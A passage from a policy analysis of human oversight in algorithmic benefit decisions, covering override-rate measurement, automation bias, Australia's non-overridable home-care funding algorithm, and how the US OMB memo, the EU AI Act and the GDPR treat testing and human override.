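Offices A and B would publish the same override rate, although A improves on its system's decisions and B makes them worse. Offices C and D both have rates like that of Poland's job centres, but C catches half of a small number of errors and D misses nearly all of a large number. So the Polish rate alone isn't enough to show that clerks were careless. But they corrected very few profiles through overrides, so if more than a few profiles in a hundred were wrong, most of the errors must have got through. At the other extreme, the Joint Research Centre's professionals went against the AI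 in almost half of their choices and still passed on its discrimination. Assessors in Australia's home-care system have no power to override, so their rate is zero whatever they notice.

A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating because it may follow a software update or a new target. A delegate whose rate is far from her colleagues' may also deserve attention, provided her manager starts by reviewing her cases rather than by assuming that a particular rate is normal.

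To learn *h*, *c* and *f*, the agency has to recheck claims that officials approved as well as claims that they changed. In the office with 1,000 claims and 77 overrides, a team could recheck every override and a random 200 of the 923 approvals. Among the overrides, it would find 40 claims that the delegates had corrected, 10 they had changed from one wrong class to another, and 27 they had changed from right to wrong. Among the 200 approvals, it would expect to find about 11 wrong classes, which suggests about 50 among all 923. A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate, but it is enough to distinguish an office that misses 50 errors from one that misses 200.

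The recheckers need better information than the delegate had, so in Pryor's case someone has to telephone her and ask about the bad mornings. They should also not know what the system or the delegate chose, or they may just agree with one of them. An ordinary second decision isn't reliable enough to judge the first one by. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of refusals in the SNAP programme are wrong.

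Planting errors takes fewer resources, and it works with delegates much as it does with citizens. A manager can mix test claims in with the real ones, as long as nothing from the test goes out to a claimant. Some test claims have known faults, and others have correct but surprising classes. She can see which of them the delegates change and afterwards show the delegates what they missed, which is feedback that the Joint Research Centre's professionals lacked.

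### Spatola's argument about efficiency

Nicolas Spatola, a social psychologist, thinks governments are asking the wrong question when they check whether a human is involved. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he argues that tools designed to save time weaken the judgement that is supposed to control them. A system that gives direct answers saves effort, so people rely on it more over time. In his research, people who had come to rely on such a system were worse at detecting even obvious errors. Heavy workloads and productivity targets make this worse, because questioning an output takes time and managers reward accepting it. Spatola calls human review under these conditions "procedural theater".

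Ben Green, an American scholar, argues more broadly against policies that rely on human oversight. Spatola specifically blames the pursuit of efficiency, and the evidence supports some parts of that argument better than others.

The distinction between a person's presence and her judgement is well supported. Caseworkers in Los Angeles were present for every answer, but when the chatbot's suggestion was wrong, most followed it or gave another wrong answer. The claim that reliance grows with use has weaker support outside Spatola's own experiments. In Los Angeles, agreement with the chatbot did not change significantly over the 45 questions, though one sitting is too short to form a habit. Use declined during the 14-week pilot that Digital Government Hub described, so growing dependence isn't inevitable. Those caseworkers may have become more discriminating, or they may just have found the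 chatbot a nuisance.

Targets can't fully explain this either, because neither the Los Angeles caseworkers nor the European professionals had a quota, and both groups were bad at telling when to disagree. The caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so they weren't using the chatbot to answer faster. They spent some of the 37 seconds reading the suggestion, which left less time for the question itself, but an extra minute would probably have helped little without a policy manual to consult.

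Spatola's point about workload is most convincing where an official has the means to notice an error. A delegate with the caseworker's notes on her screen can see that class 2 looks wrong, but with forty claims to finish she has a strong reason to let some errors through. The Colorado results fit this account, since adjudicators did better work without a backlog, but they also fit the other explanations that Magesh and colleagues give. None of the experiments described here varied the workload or the targets to measure their effect on *h*.

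The design of the tool may matter as much as the target. Spatola distinguishes systems that give an answer from those that help people deliberate. Colorado's model suggested questions to ask, and all eight adjudicators said it was important to edit its drafts. Spatola also cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided. That could account for the police officers whose trust did not change when they saw explanations. The delegate could compare the class with the caseworker's notes in seconds if her screen showed the line "Two adults in household; can wash: yes", but not if it showed a six-page account of the points system.

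Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated use, and Pryor's agency could test the effect of workload at the same time. The agency could randomly assign some delegates 33 claims an afternoon and others 40, plant the same errors in both sets, and repeat the test after six months. If the delegates with 33 claims catch many more errors without changing more correct classes to wrong ones, the agency has evidence for a lower target. If both groups miss the same errors, delegates probably need better information about the claimant before they need more time.

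## A hard case: the Australian home-care algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

Even with fewer claims and better notes, delegates in Australia's home-care system could not correct a funding level they think is wrong, because an algorithm sets the level and they have no power to change it. The programme, Support at Home, began on 1 November 2025 with a new Aged Care Act and pays for care so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. At the end of June 2026 more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages, and more than 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

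### From an interview to a funding level

A caseworker, called an assessor, interviews the older person and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). If the person's condition calls for it, she adds the results of one or more of 11 clinical tests, such as memory or mobility tests. The organisations that do the assessments share $1.5 billion in five-year contracts, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

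An algorithm then processes the answers in three steps, described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom-of-information law. The first step identifies what the person can and can't do. The second considers how well existing help already meets those needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support. The person is then found ineligible, given a place in a separate home-support programme, or assigned one of eight Support at Home levels. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts the lowest level at $10,731 a year and the highest at $78,106. Moving up or down one level changes a person's funding by between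 about $5,300 and $20,000.

A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which determines how long the person waits. The two results can be badly matched. The broadcaster SBS reported that John Wilson, who was almost 92, received a Level 7 package worth $58,000 a year, more than his family had expected. But the algorithm ranked him as low priority, so he faced a ten-month wait for the money.

Legally, a delegate decides the level. The Act requires this decision to follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and the department interprets those criteria as allowing only the level the algorithm produces. On that reading, the delegate's decision is still separate from the algorithm's output, but she cannot choose a different level. The caseworker has some say over the support plan within the limits of the result, as Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* notes.

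The department says none of this is artificial intelligence and calls it a rule-based process, according to HelloCare (2025), an Australian news site about aged care. That description fits the first two steps, which the Rules set out. The third step uses regression equations, according to an internal email an official wrote in October 2025, and the Rules do not contain those equations. It would be more accurate to describe the process as rules followed by a statistical formula. The Allegheny tool also uses regression to turn facts about a family into a risk score.

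### What the 22,002 assessments could test

Caseworkers carried out 22,002 assessments in a live trial that began in April 2023 and was planned to last three months. Taylor Fry, the consultants the department hired to review the data, described the trial's primary goal as collecting a large sample to refine the classification system. The algorithm still had to be built from this data, so the trial couldn't show whether the finished version gave people the right level.

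Taylor Fry judged whether the data were good enough to build a system that would operate alongside funding assessments rather than determine funding directly. They did not review the modelling, and they wrote that it was outside their scope to examine whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it directly affect funding. They understood that the department would test the model substantially and that the results would inform how far a person kept the final say.

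The trial collected little data on some conditions. Caseworkers used each of the tests for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression in fewer than 3% of assessments, or with fewer than about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for them. Few caseworkers used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department told them how important these were.

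HelloCare (2026) reports that the department's secretary, its most senior official, confirmed that the algorithm had not been trialled in its final form before the rollout. The consultants' account of the 2023 trial is consistent with this. Later accounts of the Senate's hearings said that nobody had ever trialled the algorithm, but that broader claim is less well supported. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that an outside organisation had looked at the data, but that no provider, advocacy group or expert had audited the results.

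Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigated the system and published his report on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department defended its testing by citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which had informed changes to the classification algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports the sharper criticism that the government's public statements had given the impression that this work concerned the current model.

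The 200,000 assessments are the department's stronger evidence, because they came from a year of ordinary work and a team can learn a lot from that many cases. But if the department used them to change the algorithm, they can't also serve as a test of the changed version. A test also needs a right answer to compare with the algorithm's. Senator David Pocock suggested a way to get one when he told officials that they had not asked clinicians to judge independently what each person in a set of cases needed. Hindustan Times describes a more demanding standard, checking whether the recommended services lead to good results for people with different needs. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. The designers relied instead on experts' estimates of how much support a given set of answers called for.

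A much smaller test might have exposed the problem with priorities. Motor neurone disease gradually paralyses people and often kills them within a few years. It is rare, so twelve randomly chosen assessments would probably include nobody who has it. But if the algorithm gave too low a priority to half the people with the disease, an official who watched caseworkers put three of them through the finished tool would have had an 88% chance of seeing at least one of these errors. The caseworker could then have explained what a ten-month wait would mean for that person. The department did run user acceptance tests on an aged-care software release in May 2025, but such tests could miss this problem because an algorithm may match its specification exactly and still give a dying person too low a priority.

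Somebody would have had to think of recruiting people with motor neurone disease to try the system before launch. Their association could have suggested it, but officials told a Senate committee that they had consulted providers only to a limited extent, according to AAP's *Minister backs aged care automation likened to robodebt*. The Ombudsman found no meaningful consultation on the current model.

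### How the override disappeared

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The Busselton-Dunsborough Times' *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* likewise places the decision in the budget process and attributes it to Anthony Albanese's government. The government presented that budget in May 2024, about 18 months before the new law took effect. If these accounts are right, the government settled the role of the human decision-maker before the department had a final algorithm to test.

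However, HelloCare found that a departmental guide from May 2025 explicitly allowed caseworkers to accept or adjust the tool's results. A delegate commenting on a later article, published in February (HelloCare, 2026), said that staff had also been promised the option of an override in training in May 2025.

The correction came on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, when the department published a new manual. Officials had been circulating "dot points on override" in mid-October. In the manual's covering message, the department told caseworkers not to use the override to change someone's ongoing home-support level, for example from 3 to 4. They could still use it to recommend a short-term pathway (restorative, end-of-life or transition care), or to recommend residential care if they were not also recommending ongoing home support. In its briefing notes, the department ruled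 out an exception for First Nations people but told caseworkers to consider using culturally appropriate tests.

The software still has an override function, with a prompt for a reason. According to the briefing notes, the department would monitor overrides and raise any that broke the new guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though in a "supportive and educational" way at first. Australian assessors have a field for disagreeing with the software, which Joan Pryor's caseworker lacked, but they are instructed not to use it.

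The department based the instruction on legal advice. Rule 81-10 defines who qualifies for each level, and in the department's view a delegate can't lawfully approve a level whose criteria the person doesn't meet. Senator Paul Scarr objected in a speech to the Senate that the rule does not mention overriding, and he raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease (Scarr, *Senate Speech*). Both may be right, because a rule that defines exactly who gets level 4 can exclude everyone else without mentioning overrides. If the department's reading is correct, restoring the power to override would require a change in the law, not just a new manual.

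It is harder to explain why the guidance changed so late. The government may have made its choice in 2024 without the people who wrote the 2025 training knowing about it. Or officials may have worked out only in October 2025 what the new rules implied. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson as saying that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created. That fits the second explanation better, though both could be true.

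### The case for treating everyone alike

Ministers and officials have defended the system mainly on the grounds of consistency. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, did so in Parliament in February 2026, when the independent MP Monique Ryan asked him whether the reforms were "robo aged care", as Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reports. Put together from such statements and the department's papers, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

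1. Public money for home care is limited.
2. It is fair to share limited money so that people with the same needs get the same amount.
3. Caseworkers and delegates judge the same needs differently.
4. With an override, a person's funding would depend partly on who assessed them.
5. So caseworkers and delegates should not have an override.

The concern about money is serious, because if overrides moved 5% of the 390,000 people with packages up one level, the extra cost would be between about $100 million and $390 million a year. Critics reply that the government isn't spending what it has. HeadTopics reports that the MP Rebekha Sharkie put the last financial year's underspend at $1.4 billion, and that she cited industry figures suggesting providers could have served 30,000 more people. Rae blamed a lack of capacity among providers. If he is right, carers are scarcer than money, but giving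 one person more care still leaves less for others. If Sharkie is right, the government caused part of the scarcity, which makes scarcity a weaker reason to deny anyone a higher level.

The algorithm compares recorded answers, and people with identical answers can have different needs, so it can fall short of equal funding for equal needs, a principle few people would object to. Someone recovering from a hip operation and someone with early motor neurone disease may both need help with washing and stairs today. In six months, the person who had the operation may need no help, while the person with motor neurone disease may need help with everything. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) called on the Ombudsman to examine the algorithm itself, not just the complaints about it. One complaint in the Ombudsman's eventual report came from the family of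 a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

In June 2026 the government announced new rules that give priority to people with motor neurone disease, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*. This is sensible on the government's own terms, because it treats everyone with the disease alike and helps people who would never have complained. However, a person with another fast-moving illness has to wait until the government writes a rule for that illness too. An override can help in cases that nobody has thought to list.

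The claim that caseworkers differ is very plausible. The delegate who complained to HelloCare about the lost override also said that some caseworkers record clinically inaccurate information, and that this affects the outcome. UA.News reports that the Ombudsman found the department did not verify whether all caseworkers held the required clinical qualifications. But this evidence also weakens the argument for banning overrides, because it shows that the differences arise in the answers caseworkers enter into the algorithm. One caseworker may test a woman's memory and another may not think of it, as happened in the first months of the trial. The algorithm then receives different answers about the same woman and may assign her different levels. A ban on overrides leaves that inconsistency in place and stops a delegate who notices it from correcting the level herself. She can ask for a correction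 only if she can point to an error in the assessment.

A ban on overrides may even make the answers less reliable. A caseworker who is sure that a man needs level 5, and knows which answers lead there, could alter them slightly. To use an override, she would have had to give a reason that the department could check, whereas an altered answer leaves no such record. How often this happens is unknown.

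Overrides would bring back some variation, but an agency can limit it. The department could require evidence for each override, have a second delegate approve it, and compare override rates between assessment organisations. Its software already prompts for reasons, and its staff already monitor who uses the function. The government has a good argument against letting every caseworker change any level at will, but that argument doesn't show that a controlled override would be worse than none.

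The argument also assumes that the algorithm is accurate, which the five steps leave out. If it places people too low, consistency means that everyone in the same position gets equally too little help. Hindustan Times suggests that this may be happening and that the algorithm may underestimate needs related to cognition, safety and complex care. It also argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound. The compounding is less certain, because independent errors can partly cancel out when a formula combines several results. Near the boundary between two levels, though, even a small error can cost someone thousands of dollars a year.

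The case for an override also has a gap, because nobody has measured whether caseworkers in this system would correct more wrong levels than they would introduce. The Los Angeles caseworkers would have introduced more errors than they corrected if they had been overruling any reasonably accurate chatbot. Australian caseworkers probably have a better chance, since they have met the person and the algorithm has only their answers, but this still needs to be tested.

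Caseworkers have to answer to families for a result they can't change. The department's briefing notes told assessment organisations that caseworkers play "a critical role" in good outcomes by using their clinical judgement to complete the tool. That makes it easy to blame a wrong level on whoever filled in the form. Pocock asked officials what assessors were for if they could not override the tool and it took no account of their qualitative input. Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the tool, described her "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm.

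### What the requests for review show

In March 2026 Rae said the tool was doing a good job, citing 800 complaints among 180,000 assessments, or less than half a per cent. The complaint rate is weak evidence of accuracy. If the algorithm had put one person in ten at the wrong level, 800 complaints would mean that fewer than one in twenty of those 18,000 people had complained. Many would not know that their level was wrong, and others would be too ill or tired to argue, or glad to be getting anything.

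HelloCare (2026) reported in June that people had made 989 requests for review since November, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. AAP's account of a Senate hearing puts the recent number at more than 1,000, which makes the 989 credible, but the 2024–25 figure lacks similar support. If both figures are right, the monthly rate of requests rose about ninefold.

Review requests can rise ninefold without assessments becoming nine times worse. A new programme with new levels gives people more to question, and many learned from news coverage that they could ask for a review. Removing the override would also increase requests by itself, because a disagreement that a delegate could once have resolved by correcting the level before signing now requires a formal request. The older person or a registered supporter must make that request in writing within 28 days of the notice.

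According to Aged Care Guide, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. These add up to 541, which leaves 65 of the reported 606 finished reviews unexplained.

The success rate is 59% if one counts only the decisions that reviewers either affirmed or changed (132 of 224), or 22% if one counts all 606. Neither is the algorithm's error rate, because people ask for a review when they think they will gain from one, and those with a strong case or a determined relative are more likely to see it through. Reviewers changed 132 decisions, but the figures set no upper limit on how many others would have been changed on review.

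The department needs to know why reviewers changed those decisions before it can learn from them whether to fix the interviews or the criteria first. The Rules define the criteria for each level, so a reviewer who accepts the recorded answers seems to have no more freedom than the delegate had. Perhaps most of the 132 people had wrong or missing answers in their assessments, in which case better interviews would prevent many of the mistakes. If reviewers found the answers right but the level still unsuitable, the criteria need to change.

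### The Ombudsman's report and the route planned for 2027

By early July 2026 the Senate had passed an opposition bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor party voted against it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae promised a form of human oversight that the government would design itself. Aged Care Insite reported that the bill then stalled when Labor moved to shut down debate.

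Anderson's report in October found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that a reasonable person would lack confidence in its fairness and in the consistency the government claims for it. Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, the official who mentioned the regression equations had written that it was not a black box and that independent experts could scrutinise it. The two accounts differ because people inside the department could read the formula but those whose funding depended on it could not. On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the classification algorithm. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

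He did not test whether the levels were clinically right or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that he said many outcomes were inappropriate, but he can only have based that on the complaints and evidence he received. His strongest findings, which concern the law, the explanations and the department's supervision of its contractors, would hold even if the algorithm were fairly accurate.

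One of his ten recommendations was a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed instead to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. Under the plan CareVision (2026) described in July, a clinical delegate who thinks a result doesn't reflect someone's needs would refer the case to the department. Details such as eligibility and review times were still undecided.

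| Way to change a wrong level | Who starts it | When | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing override | Caseworker or delegate | Before the decision | Short-term pathways and residential care only |
| Correction | Delegate | Within 42 days of the decision | Needs an error in the assessment |
| Review | Older person or registered supporter | Within 28 days of the notice | The older person has to know and ask |
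| Planned referral to the department | Delegate | From January 2027 | Exceptional circumstances only |
| Override in the stalled bill | Qualified caseworker | At the assessment | Needs a clinical judgement that the result is inaccurate |

The planned referral has some merit because a small team that sees every unusual case can treat them consistently, which addresses much of the government's worry about thousands of caseworkers making their own exceptions. It also spares a sick person from having to start the challenge. But assessors could only escalate a case, not override the result, so the person has to wait while somebody else decides, and Anderson doubted that referral would be enough. It can work only if the department's reviewers have the legal power to depart from the criteria that bind the delegate. It also needs a deadline, since John Wilson could not have waited many weeks.

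In November 2026 a Senate committee published an interim report with 19 recommendations. It asked the government to change the law immediately so that clinicians can override the algorithms during assessments. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* says that the committee was also concerned about a new priority mechanism for people with complex needs, which critics find too inflexible. Anderson, the Ombudsman, would give the override power to the delegate, who signs the decision but works from what the caseworker recorded. The committee would give it to the person who talks to the older person. This makes better use of what the caseworker sees and hears, but under the Ombudsman's proposal fewer people would make exceptions and a second person would check each one.

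The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets levels and priorities, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. Earlier in 2026 it had set aside $18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. A small part of that sum could pay for the test that Pocock described. Clinicians would visit a random sample of older people, plus extra people with rare or fast-moving illnesses, and choose a level for each without knowing the algorithm's choice. The original caseworkers would already have privately recorded the level they would have chosen. Comparing the three answers would show how often the algorithm is wrong, for whom, and whether the caseworkers, who now cannot overrule it, would have done better.

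## What current rules require, and of whom

The Australian health department reads the law as allowing home-care delegates to choose only the level the algorithm produces. Most rules on government AI are less definite. They call for testing and human oversight but let the agency decide who does each. The rules differ on whether anyone must watch members of the public try the system before launch, and on whether a particular person has the power to overrule its output.

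The table compares seven texts. The United States has M-25-21, a White House memo to federal agencies. The European Union has the AI Act and, for personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Britain has its own version of the GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended, and the *AI Playbook*, a guide for civil servants. Canada has the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and Australia has the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government.

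| Rule | Test before launch | Who must watch the public try it | Power to overrule an output | Who holds it | If an agency breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: M-25-21 | Required for high-impact AI | Nobody; observing users is a suggestion | "Human oversight, intervention" suited to the use | Not named | It must stop using the AI; the public can't enforce the memo |
| EU: AI Act | Required of the provider | Nobody | Required for high-risk AI | People the agency assigns | Fines, if national law applies them to public bodies |
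| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Impact assessment for risky processing | Nobody | Human intervention in some fully automated decisions | Someone able to change the decision, according to regulators | Complaints, court action, sometimes fines |
| UK: data-protection law | Impact assessment for risky processing | Nobody | Human intervention when the person asks | The agency | Reprimands, orders, fines, court action |
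| UK: *AI Playbook* | Full testing of chatbots and similar tools | Nobody | "Meaningful human control" | Not named | No penalty of its own |
| Canada: Directive | Data and model; outside review from level II | Nobody | A human takes the final decision at levels III and IV | Not named | Whatever measures the Treasury Board chooses |
| Australia: AI policy | Impact assessment for uses above a threshold | Nobody | No specific duty | Not named, though each such use has an owner | No penalty of its own |

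### The verbs in the American memo

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for how federal agencies run, issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memo set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect, for instance on someone's access to government services. AI used to decide claims for critical benefits counts as high-impact by default. An official who thinks a particular use isn't high-impact has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

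None of these duties would apply to Joan Pryor's points system, because the memo's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The definition does cover statistical models, however simple. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) notes that it includes even logistic regression, the technique behind the Allegheny tool. An American home-help agency that used a points table could therefore give Pryor too few hours and owe her nothing under the memo, though all the duties would apply if a statistical model made the same mistake.

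For high-impact AI, agencies must test before deployment and prepare plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes. If they can't get access to the code, model or data, they must use another method, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. An official can query a chatbot by typing questions into it, and neither method requires a member of the public to take part.

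Agencies must give end users and the public an option to submit feedback "where appropriate", and must use that feedback in their decisions about the AI. A later section of the memo lists ways to gather public input, starting with usability testing, "such as observing users interacting with the system", which is what happened in Edwin Marsh's session. But the memo only recommends that agencies take appropriate steps, which "could include" such a test, a public hearing or a comment sheet, so a comment box under an agency's form is enough. The 2018 law on digital services sets a firmer duty to test public websites with users, but it doesn't deal with overruling outputs.

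The memo is more exact about the paperwork for a launch. The agency must complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, effects and costs. A reviewer from inside the agency who took no part in development must point out concerns and gaps. Those comments go to the official who accepts the risk and signs, but the memo does not require that official to see any claimants. OMB encourages agencies to give this role to someone accountable for the programme's outcome.

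Agencies "must ensure human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", but this requirement doesn't name an official who can overrule the system or mention replacing an output. The system should also have a fail-safe "when practicable". A footnote gives part of the reason for the vagueness, which is that an automatic safety mechanism may have to act too quickly to wait for human approval. That is a good reason not to require approval of every output from every system, but a poor one for including so little about benefit claims, which can nearly always wait until an official has read the file.

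People affected by AI-enabled decisions must also have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". For Pryor, this would provide a review rather than an override.

The clearest power the memo gives any individual is the chief AI officer's power to make exceptions. She may waive a practice for one system if she finds in writing that following it would increase risk overall or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". She can't delegate this power, and she must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. She can also certify a pilot of limited scale and duration, which exempts it from the minimum practices, though the agency should still apply them where practicable. A pilot could therefore use a system on claimants before anyone had tested it on people like them.

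If a high-impact use has no waiver and doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", which is a stricter requirement than most of the other texts impose. But the memo assigns this duty to the agency and states that it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant couldn't go to court to have the system switched off.

*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin 2026) compares M-25-21 with the 2024 Biden administration memo it replaced. The older memo required a plain-language public notice and, for systems that affected people's rights, a way to opt out. It also assigned the independent review to the chief AI officer or an advisory board, whereas M-25-21 allows anyone in the agency who was not involved with the system to do it. Friedler and Selbst are more struck by how much M-25-21 kept, including the requirement that agencies comply or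 stop using the system.

### What agencies reported after April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* gives them nine questions, most of them multiple choice, to answer about each high-impact use in full operation. Agencies report whether they tested the system before deployment, but not who tested it or whether anyone outside the agency took part. They also answer questions about operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal process, but not about who can overrule an output. An agency could answer all nine questions satisfactorily even if no claimant had tried the system and no delegate could override it.

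Soon after the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, where the requirements don't apply. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the monitoring protocols and independent review were unfinished. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments, including Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services, had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied.

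The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records system. These changes may well have been right, since an office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But the nine questions no longer apply once a use loses the label, so outsiders lose the information they would need to check the change.

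Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for the independent review of a document-search tool, although the tool wasn't classed as high-impact. Agencies seem to have had easier ways to avoid the requirements than asking for a waiver.

Auditors found more gaps in the files than the inventories suggest. The Treasury's inspector general for tax examined five high-impact AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that help choose which work staff take on. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments that predated the current memo. Staff said they had checked the quality of the data, but only one of the five had records of such testing. IRS policy makes one senior data official responsible for setting up independent reviews of every high-impact use, but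 that alone didn't produce the documents. IRS managers said in July 2026 that they were still waiting for guidance from the Treasury.

The Department of Agriculture, which oversees the SNAP food programme, missed the deadline altogether, according to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*. Its inspector general also found that 73 of 82 AI uses lacked the security authorisation that every system needs, and warned that relying on self-reporting can create a false sense of security. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommended a risk assessment and an impact analysis before any AI goes onto the department's network. That audit was mainly about security, so it can't show whether staff could correct a wrong output.

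### The power to override in the EU's AI Act

Of the seven texts, the AI Act is the most explicit about overruling. It classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

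Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the agency, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". That covers much of what Pryor's delegate needed. She had the authority, and "support" could reasonably include the caseworker's notes and enough time to read them, although the article doesn't spell this out. The agency still chooses the people, and could pick its delegates, who see each claim before the decision, or a central unit that samples old claims once a month, which would be too late for most claimants.

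A public body also has to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system. Article 27 requires this assessment to describe the human oversight measures and what the agency will do if a risk materialises, including how it will handle complaints. The agency must notify a national regulator of the results. An agency could describe its oversight measures without identifying which post may override an output, though the assessment would be a natural place to record this.

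The Act's testing rules apply mainly to the provider. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market or into service, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. An accuracy test on stored cases fits that description well, but Marsh's session fits it badly because its most useful result was a remark that nobody had thought to measure.

Under Article 60, providers may also test a system in real-world conditions outside official test environments. The provider needs a plan that the regulator has approved, and the trial can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent and may leave at any time. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. These are good protections for people in a live trial, but the Act doesn't require anyone to run one or to sit with a claimant during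 it.

None of these duties binds a benefits agency yet. In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed them for this class of system from August of that year to 2 December 2027. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. The Act would probably never cover Pryor's points table, because its introductory text excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but each member state decides how far fines apply to its own public bodies.

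### How a human reviewer can take a system outside the rules

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside the rule. An agency that wants to avoid Article 22 therefore has a reason to put an official at the end of the process, whether or not she can do anything useful.

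Joint guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities require human review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Under the Dutch authority's guidance on meaningful human intervention, organisations should consider the people, technology, process and governance together.

In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as the decision because lenders drew strongly on it. On these tests, Pryor's agency would have trouble arguing that a human decided her claim, because the delegate had the legal authority to decide it but didn't have the caseworker's notes. The outcome is uncertain, though, because the court didn't say how strongly an official must rely on an output before it counts as the decision.

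If Article 22 does apply, the claimant's protection depends on the agency's legal basis for automating the decision. Where the agency relies on consent or a contract, she can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on a statute, which must provide suitable safeguards. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing, and the agency should seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate". Asking Marsh for his views on the form would have told the agency little, because he thought he had answered it fully.

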